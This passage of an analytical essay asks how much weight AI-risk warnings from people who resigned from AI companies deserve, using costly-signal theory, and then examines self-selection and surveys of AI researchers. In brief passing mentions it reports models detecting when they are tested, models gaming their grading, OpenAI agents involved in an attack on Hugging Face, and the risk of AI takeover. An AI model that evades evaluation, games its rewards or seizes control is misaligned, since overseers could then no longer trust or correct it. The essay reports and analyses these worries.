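Economists call an act like Coxon's a costly signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find studying too much trouble. Anyone can say that AI may kill everyone without giving anything up, but resigning means giving up a job, so it can separate people who believe the warning from people who don't.

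Write *C* for what a person loses by resigning. Write *V* for what they get out of it, such as a clear conscience or the freedom to speak. The signal works perfectly when

*V* (for someone who doesn't believe the warning) < *C* < *V* (for someone who does).

If employees give up little by resigning, some who don't believe the warning may leave too, because they are bored or have a better offer. If they would give up a great deal, even people who believe the warning stay, so staying is poor evidence that an employee feels safe.

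All this concerns sincerity. To get from there to the truth of the warning, a listener has to ask how likely the person was to hold the belief if it were false. Take a researcher who would come to think AI very dangerous with probability 0.6 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't. Suppose that 5 percent of researchers who believe in the danger resign and warn the public, and that a fraction *f* of those who don't believe in it do the same for other reasons. The likelihood ratio, which the previous section used to weigh companies' warnings, is then

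(0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × *f*) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × *f*).

When *f* is also 5 percent, the ratio is 1 and the listener learns nothing from the resignation. When *f* falls to 1 percent because leaving is expensive, the ratio rises to about 1.5, and when no unbeliever would resign, it reaches 2. It can't go higher, whether the researcher gives up a month's salary or 50 million dollars, because the limit is 0.6 divided by 0.3, which measures the researcher's competence at telling a real danger from an imaginary one.

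### What four people gave up

Coxon's case is the clearest. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Mills reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before their shares begin to vest. His first shares would therefore have vested in November, the month of Anthropic's record share offering. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. He could have given the same warning two months later and been much richer, so it is hard to believe that he was pretending.

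He did keep his equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before, so he was less disinterested than he sounded. But someone trying to protect those shares would hardly have accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

He had seen firsthand how the models behave, but the most alarming part of his warning was a forecast. Fortune ran the Associated Press report *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) under a headline about what he "saw in 3 years of working at the lab". The three years covered both companies, and he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He could report from experience that models now detect when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work.

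Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which could have cost him about 2 million dollars in equity, according to Alexander. OpenAI soon said that it would not take equity away from people who refused. But Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused, and a signal depends on what the person expects to lose at the time. He later founded a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent.

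Hinton's resignation from Google in May 2023 is the most famous of the four and probably the weakest as a costly signal, because he was rich and 75 and gave up little by retiring. Fortune (2024) reports that Google had bought his company for 44 million dollars and that he had then worked there for ten years. He told an interviewer that week that he was no longer as good at technical work, forgot to do things when he programmed, and thought it was time to retire. There is no reason to doubt that he also wanted to speak without worrying about the effect on Google.

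Better evidence of Hinton's sincerity is that he changed his mind about his life's work and said that a part of him now regretted it. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Hinton was also an investor in Cohere, an AI company whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the fears of extinction "detached from the reality" of what models could do. Hinton's investment would probably suffer if the public believed his warnings.

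Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, resigned for a different reason. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that he spent months trying to stop Google from supplying AI to the Pentagon without binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He wrote a 25-page alternative contract, which Demis Hassabis passed to two policy staff, but nothing came of it. In a summary posted as turntrout, he wrote that more than 250 colleagues signed a petition he organised. He left after Google signed the deal in April 2026.

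Turner points out that people who leave a top AI company usually go to a rival and collect a large bonus. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published the essay in July. Refusing the next job is also a sacrifice, which wouldn't be included in a count of lost shares. He admits that he had already started wondering whether he could do better safety work elsewhere, but thinks he would have stayed a few more months if Google hadn't signed.

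### Resignations with other messages

Turner is worried about extinction, but he resigned over killer robots and surveillance. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left the same company in October 2026, objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) contrasts her with the researchers who quit because they feared AI might turn on humanity. Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on sending power through the electricity grid more efficiently. In her resignation letter she wrote that she could imagine a "fantasy world" in which AI helped decarbonise grids, but that racing to deploy AI agents in the real world would "definitely be a net evil".

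Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on large language models. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored relevant work, including work on reducing the problems it described, according to Fortune (2020). Gebru told a manager that she would resign after a transition period if the company didn't address her concerns. Google replied that it would not meet her conditions and was accepting her resignation immediately, Fortune (2020) reported. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition calling this "unprecedented research censorship", according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

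The theory of costly signals applies to losses that people choose, so it needs a small adjustment for Gebru, who says that Google fired her. She did choose to hold out over the paper and risk her job, much as Kokotajlo chose to risk his shares. Unlike Hinton, who left Google at 75, she wasn't rich or about to retire. Given what she risked, her warning about language models deserves at least as much credit for sincerity as his warning about extinction.

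Anyone who trusts people because they left the industry has to trust both Coxon, who thinks AI may kill everyone within a few years, and Gebru, who thinks such talk is a distraction. Many of the warnings are compatible, since language models can be biased, armies can misuse them and a later system can escape control, all in the same decade. But the people who left disagree about whether escape from control is a serious possibility, and comparing what they gave up can't show who is right.

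Sometimes a departure is not a warning. Dean, Google's chief scientist by 2026, had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons, so Turner hoped he would threaten to resign over the Pentagon deal. Dean stayed when Google signed, then left that summer to launch a start-up. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured the pledge by leaving, but conceded that no public information tied the decision to the Pentagon. A report he quotes says Dean's team wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up.

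### Should Hinton have spoken earlier?

Several people who had already fallen out with Google were unhappy about the attention Hinton received in 2023. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google forced out soon after Gebru, told O'Brien she was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken up during his decade in a position of power there, especially when Gebru lost her job. She called it a privilege that he could skip over discrimination, hate speech and pornography made without women's consent "to worry about something farther off".

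Meredith Whittaker was harsher. She had organised Google employees against Project Maven, a contract to analyse images from military drones, and left in 2019. She says Google pushed her out, while Google says she chose to go. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she described Hinton's interviews as an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who "didn't really show up" when Gebru, Mitchell and others took risks much earlier in their careers. She said she hadn't seen him at any rally, or heard him support the organisers when Google hired an anti-union firm. She argued that a senior person who keeps quiet while a company punishes its critics tacitly endorses the punishment.

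On 2 May 2023, the day after his departure became public, Hinton was asked in an interview for CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2023) whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru. He said that their concerns were "rather different" from his. He continued, "I think it's easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first." He then said that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

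Whittaker replied to both remarks. She said he wasn't wrong if his metric was personal ease, but employees have more power when they stay and refuse together to do the work. She thought it "stunning" to deny that present harms were existential for the people who suffer them. She heard his answer as a millionaire with investments in AI start-ups saying that those harms weren't existential to *him*.

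The complaint is fair but limited. Hinton couldn't have warned his colleagues about extinction in 2020, because he still thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. But he could have defended Gebru's freedom to publish without sharing her opinions, and his view that her concerns mattered less than his own doesn't explain why he didn't. His silence is some evidence of what he would do when speaking out was risky for him, but it is hardly any evidence about whether machines could take over, because that doesn't depend on whether he was a good colleague.

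Whittaker's point about timing also applies to others who have left the industry. If people speak out only after leaving, the public hears about a problem years after someone inside first noticed it, when the company may already have sold the system to millions of customers.

### Old knowledge and new interests

People who leave a company keep what they learned there, but they stop learning about it from the inside. When an interviewer asked Hinton in April 2025 why Google had abandoned its promise not to make military AI, he said he could only speculate, because "I don't have any inside information" (quoted in Turner). Kokotajlo's direct knowledge of OpenAI ends in 2024. Even Coxon, whose knowledge was current in September 2026, could not say much about the models that had frightened his former colleagues by late November, unless he had seen early versions.

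How much leaving the industry affects a warning's credibility depends on what the warning is based on. Hinton said he changed his mind in 2023 partly because of the performance of systems like GPT-4, which anyone could try. His other reason was that thousands of copies of one model can study different data and then share everything they have learned, whereas a person can pass on knowledge only slowly, by teaching. Neither reason depended on confidential information from Google, so leaving the company did not make either one outdated.

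A pioneer's expertise can become outdated even while they keep their access. Hinton's best-known success in AI came in 2012, when he and two students built a neural network that recognised objects in photographs. He understands how such networks learn as well as anyone. But companies now train models to act as agents, writing programs and using other software for hours at a time, and people who do that work every day are likely to know more than he does about how it goes wrong. Hinton acknowledged another limit to his expertise on CNN, saying he was "not an expert on how to do regulation".

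Paul Christiano is harder to dismiss on these grounds. He helped pioneer training models from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. He left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and in 2023 he put the chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level at 50/50. In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that models are learning to game the grading instead of helping people.

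His account of how training goes wrong is central to his expertise and matches what people inside the companies describe. His three-year figure is a different kind of claim, because it depends on forecasts of how fast models will improve and how well companies will restrain them, and on a judgement that a model which cheats on tests might go on to seize power. Others with similar training put the odds much lower.

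By then he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit. The estimate he gave after deciding to go back seems more credible than the older one from his years outside, since by 2026 he had seen about three more years of progress in AI. If leaving the industry made a warning credible, listeners should have preferred the older estimate.

People who leave the industry also gain new interests to protect. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani, and hardly anyone had heard of him the day before. Gebru founded a research institute after leaving Google (Fortune, 2022), and it needs donors, as does Kokotajlo's nonprofit. All three would find it embarrassing to admit in a few years that they were wrong. Each of them made a sacrifice by leaving, but that is better evidence of what they believed then than of what they would admit now.

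Regret is also an interest, though not a financial one. Whittaker spoke of the "glow" of Hinton's penitence, and someone who feels guilty about inventing a technology may think it more dangerous than it is. But most inventors would rather feel proud than guilty, so they are probably more often tempted to play the danger down.

A resignation isn't necessary for credibility either. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's account. Hubinger kept his job. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), quotes Amodei as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" and concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts. That is slightly too strong, because they may differ on how likely Anthropic is to cut corners. But a resignation does mainly show what someone thinks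 people should do about the danger. Coxon decided that he shouldn't help build such systems, while Hubinger decided to stay and try to make them safe. Their choices are much weaker evidence of which of them thinks the danger is greater.

### Three winners of the same award

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* collects their statements about the dangers, but warns that its selection of both people and quotations is probably biased.

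In 2018 LeCun said that people should not worry about "the Terminator scenario". That same year Bengio called fears of self-improving superintelligence "not realistic" and incompatible with how people then built AI. Hinton thought machines smarter than people were decades away. Anyone who deferred to the three pioneers in 2018 would have felt safe. By May 2023 Hinton and Bengio were alarmed and LeCun was not, so anyone who deferred to the majority would have been alarmed too, even though all three had the same prize and the same achievements in both years.

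Leaving a company doesn't explain the split either. Bengio, the only one of the three who had never taken a job with a technology giant, changed his mind without leaving an employer, and LeCun still held the same opinion after he left Meta.

Temperament may account for some of the difference. Bengio told O'Brien that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but that Hinton was "kind of a pessimistic person" and he himself was more of an optimist. Hinton told a reporter that week that people who are mildly depressed tend to estimate risks correctly, and "I'm mildly depressed. Which is why I'm scared." He was partly joking, but even a great scientist's estimate reflects more than science.

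The award can't settle the matter, so a listener has to look at the arguments. The pioneers do engage with each other on one point. LeCun argued in 2018 that the desire to take over the world is correlated with testosterone, not with intelligence, so a clever machine would have no reason to want power. Hinton has a good reply to the testosterone remark, which is, in effect, that a machine wouldn't need the desire. If a system can set its own subgoals, it will find that more control helps with almost any task, much as money helps with almost any plan.

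LeCun also argues that engineers can restrain such systems. In March 2023 he wrote that people had "ridiculously overblown" the problem of aligning AI and underestimated their ability to solve it. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against this view, but it isn't decisive, because OpenAI's agents weren't trying to take over anything larger and better safeguards might have stopped them. The strength of this evidence doesn't depend on whether any of the three has won a prize.

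### Agreements not to criticise

The public hears only from former employees who are free to talk. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which someone promises not to criticise a company, usually in return for money. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who by May 2024 had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

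Such a contract biases public testimony in the company's favor. A former employee who thought OpenAI was careful could say so publicly, while one who thought it reckless had to keep quiet or risk losing a fortune. The contracts were also secret, so an outsider who noticed that dozens of people had left without complaint could not tell whether they were content or legally bound to keep quiet, and might reasonably have taken their silence as a good sign.

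The threat is also strongest against long-serving employees with a lot of vested equity, who are likely to know most about how the company makes decisions. Someone who leaves before any shares vest, as Coxon did at Anthropic, has nothing for that company to take back. Experienced insiders are therefore the most likely to stay silent, while those who speak are more often newcomers, people who are already rich, or people who feel strongly enough to give up their equity. This last group makes leavers who speak look more alarmed than leavers in general, and that group's departure may also change the balance of opinion among those who stay.

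In 2024, OpenAI promised to stop taking equity from people who refused to sign non-disparagement agreements. This removed the harshest penalty for refusing, but it did not by itself reveal who had already signed what. Kokotajlo could say that he had refused, and another former employee announced that he was under no such obligation to OpenAI. Former employees can make such statements with little difficulty, and doing so makes both their praise and their silence much easier to interpret.

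## How far does self-selection explain what each group believes?

Contracts that forbid criticism affect which views the public hears from people in AI, and so does self-selection. People choose which field to enter, when to leave it and whether to talk to reporters partly based on what they already think about AI. As a result, a group's opinions can be very different from those of the wider population even if its members know nothing that outsiders don't.

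People in this dispute tend to notice self-selection in their opponents. A critic says that AI safety researchers would probably not have taken the job unless they already thought AI was dangerous. A safety researcher could reply that people who audit software for bias also expect to find problems. Both remarks are fair, but how much they explain depends on how strong the selection is.

### Joining a field

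Suppose that 20 percent of 1,000 young AI researchers are seriously worried about existential risk. If 25 percent of the worried ones go into AI safety, and 5 percent of the others do too, perhaps because the problems are interesting or a job came up, the field gains 50 worried people (200 × 0.25) and 40 others (800 × 0.05). About 56 percent of the new safety researchers are then worried, compared with 16 percent of the 910 who chose other work. This gap of about 40 percentage points exists before anyone in the example has studied the danger, but a pollster might wrongly conclude that the safety researchers are worried because they have studied it closely.

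This calculation works like the earlier one for warnings. The odds that a researcher is worried start at 0.25, and worried researchers are five times as likely to join, so the odds among those who join are 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, a probability of 56 percent. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 would have raised everyone's opinion by the same amount, so we can't tell from the pollster's figure whether the safety researchers learned something or were already worried when they arrived.

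Builders are selected for a different belief, that AI will become very powerful. Someone who thinks AI is a fad is unlikely to spend ten years training models, so nearly everyone at an AI company shares this belief. Amodei and Huang both hold it, though they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than the same agreement between two people chosen at random. It is harder to guess whether self-selection makes builders more or less alarmed. Some people who fear AI refuse to work on it, while others, such as Hubinger, take a job at an AI company because they hope to make the technology safer.

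Impact scholarship attracts people who think that present harms matter and that there will be time to study them. A sociologist who expects superintelligence within five years probably won't spend four years studying gunshot detectors in Chicago, and someone who thinks biased software is a minor fault that the next version will fix won't write a thesis on it.

Professional habits also affect which views people express. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where the academics disliked speculating about the distant future. The author traces this to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. A young researcher who enjoys arguing about superintelligence may get little encouragement from such colleagues and go elsewhere.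 But people who are cautious in public may still believe the predictions. Some AI researchers, when asked, say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

### Leaving it

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees, 30 percent of whom are worried. Over a few years, half of the worried employees and 10 percent of the rest leave.

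| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees at the start | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Those who leave | 150 | 70 | 68% |
| Those who stay | 150 | 630 | 19% |

A journalist who interviews the leavers will describe a company full of frightened people, while a manager who surveys the remaining staff will find that four in five are calm. Both are reporting honestly, though each might suspect the other of lying. A television programme that invites one leaver and one stayer every week will lead viewers to think that 44 percent of leavers and stayers combined are worried. The programme would need to invite seven stayers for every two leavers to give viewers the correct figure.

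Nobody has published the real rates for Anthropic or OpenAI, and selection could also work in the opposite direction. An employee who decides that the danger is exaggerated may tire of earnest colleagues and move to a company that talks about it less. Unvested shares discourage worried and unworried employees alike from leaving. Mills reported that many employees at the two companies were alarmed in November 2026, which suggests that many of the worried ones had stayed.

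Departures are harder to see among researchers, who can change subject without resigning. A scholar of algorithmic bias who becomes convinced that extinction is the greater danger will probably start to work on that, and a pollster will then count them as a safety researcher. A safety researcher who decides that the risk is tiny has little reason to continue. Because each field loses members who come to disagree with its prevailing view, its average opinion can stay the same for years while individuals change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor are exceptions, since they came to expect much more from AI and kept studying its effects.

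### Getting quoted

The public hears from only a few of the people who leave. Suppose 15 of the 150 worried leavers and one of the 70 others get into the news. Then 15 of the 16 former employees the public hears from, or 94 percent, are worried, although only 30 percent of the original staff were.

Coxon's resignation prompted this kind of search for speakers. Two days later the news outlet Zeteo published *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a list of nine AI experts warning that AI could kill everyone very soon. The list can't show how common that opinion is, because it included only people who held it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of the estimates that circulated that month, when an estimate as low as 2 percent would not have made headlines. Besides Hubinger's "greater than 10%", it includes an estimate of about 50 percent, with no time limit,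 from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if governments didn't regulate AI and companies didn't agree to slow down.

Reporters choose critics in much the same way. An editor who wants a sceptic will call someone known for memorable lines, such as Gebru's about a bridge or LeCun's "ridiculously stupid", before calling an economist who thinks the evidence is mixed. Impact scholars as a group may therefore be less scornful of extinction warnings than the ones newspapers quote.

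Open letters have a similar weakness. *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,171 signatures, but nobody knows how many employees read it and decided not to sign. Some of those who didn't sign must have disagreed, some may have worried about how their managers would react, and others probably never read it.

### The AI Impacts survey

A good survey avoids much of this self-selection, because researchers ask everyone in a population the same thing. The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In October 2023 its staff wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each respondent got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of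 the human species".

| What might cause it | People who answered | Median estimate | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second row has the higher median, even though it describes only one way the first row's outcome could happen and so can't be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts chose at random who got which. Many respondents probably gave a rough impression instead of a probability they had worked out. Grace and colleagues warn against treating the answers as reliable forecasts. They cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some rare events. Still, the survey is decent evidence that many AI researchers don't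 regard the danger as absurd.

The most common objection to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) is non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. A reader called lilly commented that only 15 percent of those invited had taken part, and that researchers who weren't concerned about AI's risks might not have opened the survey.

It is possible to work out how large the bias would have to be. In another question, which went to all respondents, 58 percent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction at 5 percent or more. Call these people worried for the moment, and suppose that worried researchers were *k* times as likely as others to take part. The odds among all the researchers invited would then be

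(0.58 / 0.42) / *k* = 1.38 / *k*.

If *k* is 1.38, exactly half of the researchers are worried. That requires only a small difference in participation, with about 17 percent of worried researchers and 13 percent of the others taking part. With any larger difference, the true median would be below 5 percent. But if *k* is 2, 41 percent of researchers are still worried, and if it is 5, an extraordinary difference, 22 percent are. The exact median is therefore much more sensitive to self-selection than the finding that a large minority of AI researchers take extinction seriously.

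In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives reasons to think *k* is close to 1. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, 50 dollars for many respondents. About 15 percent of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and extinction didn't come up until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. In 2022 Grace also varied the logos on the invitation, sometimes including that of an institute known for warning about AI, and saw no systematic effect on how many people replied.

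Her best evidence comes from people who had thought about smarter-than-human machines "a little" or "very little", the lowest option, which came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this." Their median was also 5 percent, and they are unlikely to have filled in a long questionnaire out of passion for the subject. Although these respondents are the least likely to have taken part because of their fears, they have also thought the least about the question.

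Some non-response bias surely remains. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average person to reply, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so having fewer of them lowers the overall estimate, while having fewer women raises it. In 2024 AI Impacts included a link where people who declined the survey could explain why. Only 12 did so, out of tens of thousands, and two said they didn't want the research to help campaigns to slow AI or to distract from "systemic problems". Twelve answers are too few to show how common such reasons were, but at least two researchers stayed out because of their opinions.

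AI Impacts titled its 2024 survey *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. According to the figure Alexander cites from it, the median had risen to at least 10 percent, but fewer people took part than in 2023, and those who dropped out may not have been typical.

### The 3 percent

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation published a first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers about risk. Of the 4,260 usable responses, 3,718 included an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (11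 percent), followed by misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and jobs (7 percent).

The two surveys are compatible because they asked different questions. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still be more worried about misinformation, which is already happening. The AI Impacts respondents seem to have thought this way. When they rated 11 possible scenarios, 86 percent said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues also ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. If the UCL team had asked the same people its question, it might well have got the same 3 percent.

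The 3 percent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into categories, which the team then discussed and revised, and each answer could go into as many as three. The team made separate categories for "alignment and control" (4 percent), "advanced AI" (2 percent), "safety" (1.6 percent) and "disempowerment" (1 percent). Together with existential risk, these come to 12 percent, or somewhat less if some answers went into more than one. If the team had put them all under "losing control of AI", it might have reported that as the most common worry. That would have been misleading too, since someone who is uneasy about leaving important decisions to an unaligned system may not be thinking of extinction. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective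 judgement, and that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. A person's greatest worry doesn't reliably show what they think AI will become. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24 percent disagreed, though the survey didn't define the term, so some may have had something modest in mind.

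A survey's definitions can raise its numbers as well as lower them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" here included a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars, which a bad enough cyberattack could cause without killing anyone, so the finding is less alarming than it sounds next to the other two surveys.

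### Each team's criticism of the other

O'Donovan and colleagues think the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines its value. They object that it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain the researchers' opinions are. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Scientific American had already objected to the framing in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

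The point about forecasting is fair, and Grace largely accepts it. She replies that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the survey disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The charge that the survey hides variety is weaker, because Grace and colleagues stress how much their respondents disagreed, and they asked about inequality, bias and authoritarian control as well as extinction. Two foundations, including Open Philanthropy, paid for the survey. Grace replies that she has little reason to please them, because money for such work is easy to find.

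Grace thinks the UCL survey had the weaker method. She complains that its response rate was 4 percent, that O'Donovan and colleagues seem to have done nothing to measure non-response bias, and that they left out a fifth of the completed surveys. They give the response rate as 7.6 percent. Both figures are correct, because the two teams counted different things.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
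|---|---|---|
| People invited | about 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Started the survey | 15% | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 14% | 5.3% |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 (4.3% of those invited) |
| Payment | up to 50 dollars or so | none |

The AI Impacts survey's response rate was two to three times as high, depending on the count. Its sample is smaller, but a larger sample makes estimates more precise without correcting non-response bias.

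Grace also calls the choice of people in the UCL survey "not transparent". That seems harsh now, because the 2026 paper explains that the team invited a random selection of people whose AI papers appear in a large online archive. The UCL population is broader and includes scientists who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it.

Non-response bias in the UCL survey could well favour social concerns. The people most willing to spend unpaid time on questions about responsibility and the public are probably those who already care about such things. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents are unlikely to represent the field perfectly, but they don't estimate how much difference this makes.

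### Company and university researchers

The UCL survey also allows a rough test of whether companies attract or produce different beliefs. About 77 percent of its respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and most of the rest worked in industry or the public sector. If fear of extinction came mainly from working in industry, a larger share of company researchers should have named it. According to Karanam, the share was about 3 percent both in industry and at universities and research organisations.

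So few people named existential risk that a difference of one percentage point could easily have gone unnoticed, but a share twice as large in companies would probably have shown up. The larger problem is that "industry" includes banks, carmakers and software firms as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The result counts against the idea that commercial AI research in general makes people fear extinction, but it can't show whether the few companies that build the most advanced models are different.

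Some opinions did differ between company and university researchers. Those in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as one would expect from either self-selection or self-interest. They were also more likely to name hype (7 percent against 4) or jobs (9 against 7) as their greatest worry. Almost none of them named the environment, compared with 2 percent of university researchers. Company researchers may avoid thinking about how much electricity data centres use because their employers pay for them, or people who do think about it may choose to work elsewhere.

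Company and university researchers agreed to a similar extent that most people don't understand the potential risks of AI, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Employment at a company therefore doesn't explain these beliefs. Training could explain them, and so could a profession's ordinary tendency to think well of its own expertise, since all of these researchers had chosen to publish AI research. *Visions, values, voices* found that researchers want AI to reflect human values but pay no attention to social science research. That leaves them poorly placed to judge whether computer scientists understand AI's risks better than social scientists do.

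Other differences among the UCL respondents show how much a group's average depends on who is in it. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8 percent against 4 percent), and 81 percent of the respondents were men. People who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were about five times as likely as those who didn't to worry about existential risk or alignment, and those who didn't were five times as likely to worry about hype. If an employer recruits only people who think it inevitable and a department recruits only people who doubt that, their staff will have different worries even if neither changes anyone's mind.

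### Do people worry because they know more?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers a rival explanation. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those unfamiliar with ideas from AI safety tended to be less concerned. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. This is the argument that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

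That may be true of some sceptics, but self-selection would produce the same pattern. People who are already worried read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary, while those who think the subject is silly don't bother. In the survey, the most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that their fear comes from ignorance of how the systems work.

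The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at 0.23, which means that one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. A handful of safety researchers could produce all of it. They made up 9.3 percent of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship, the same one that paid for the survey. When a small group differs from everyone else on two questions, and there is no connection between the answers within either group, the correlation in the whole sample is

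*p* × (1 − *p*) × *a* × *b*,

where *p* is the small group's share, and *a* and *b* are the distances between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. On whether the risks are overstated, the safety researchers were about 1.4 standard deviations from the rest. Suppose they were 2 standard deviations ahead in knowing the term, which is plausible for people who study the subject. The result is 0.093 × 0.907 × 2 × 1.4 = 0.24, almost exactly what Field found. So the figure might mean only that he had invited some safety researchers, who know what safety researchers know and think what they think.

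Field's survey also included an experiment, which is better evidence. The software randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read, so self-selection can't explain a difference between the groups. Three passages were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants' opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough for Field to say that the reading had any effect.

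This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. The passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people continued past them, about 22 per passage. By a common rule of thumb, a comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, or one point on Field's five-point scale. Few people change their minds that much after reading a short extract. Asking everyone the same questions before and after reading makes the test more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect a small shift.

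The AI Impacts survey is consistent with Field's correlations. Researchers who had thought more about the future of AI gave somewhat higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. But like Field's correlations, the survey doesn't show whether thinking about the subject made them more worried or whether they thought about it more because they were already worried.

### Safety leaders and a Harvard audience

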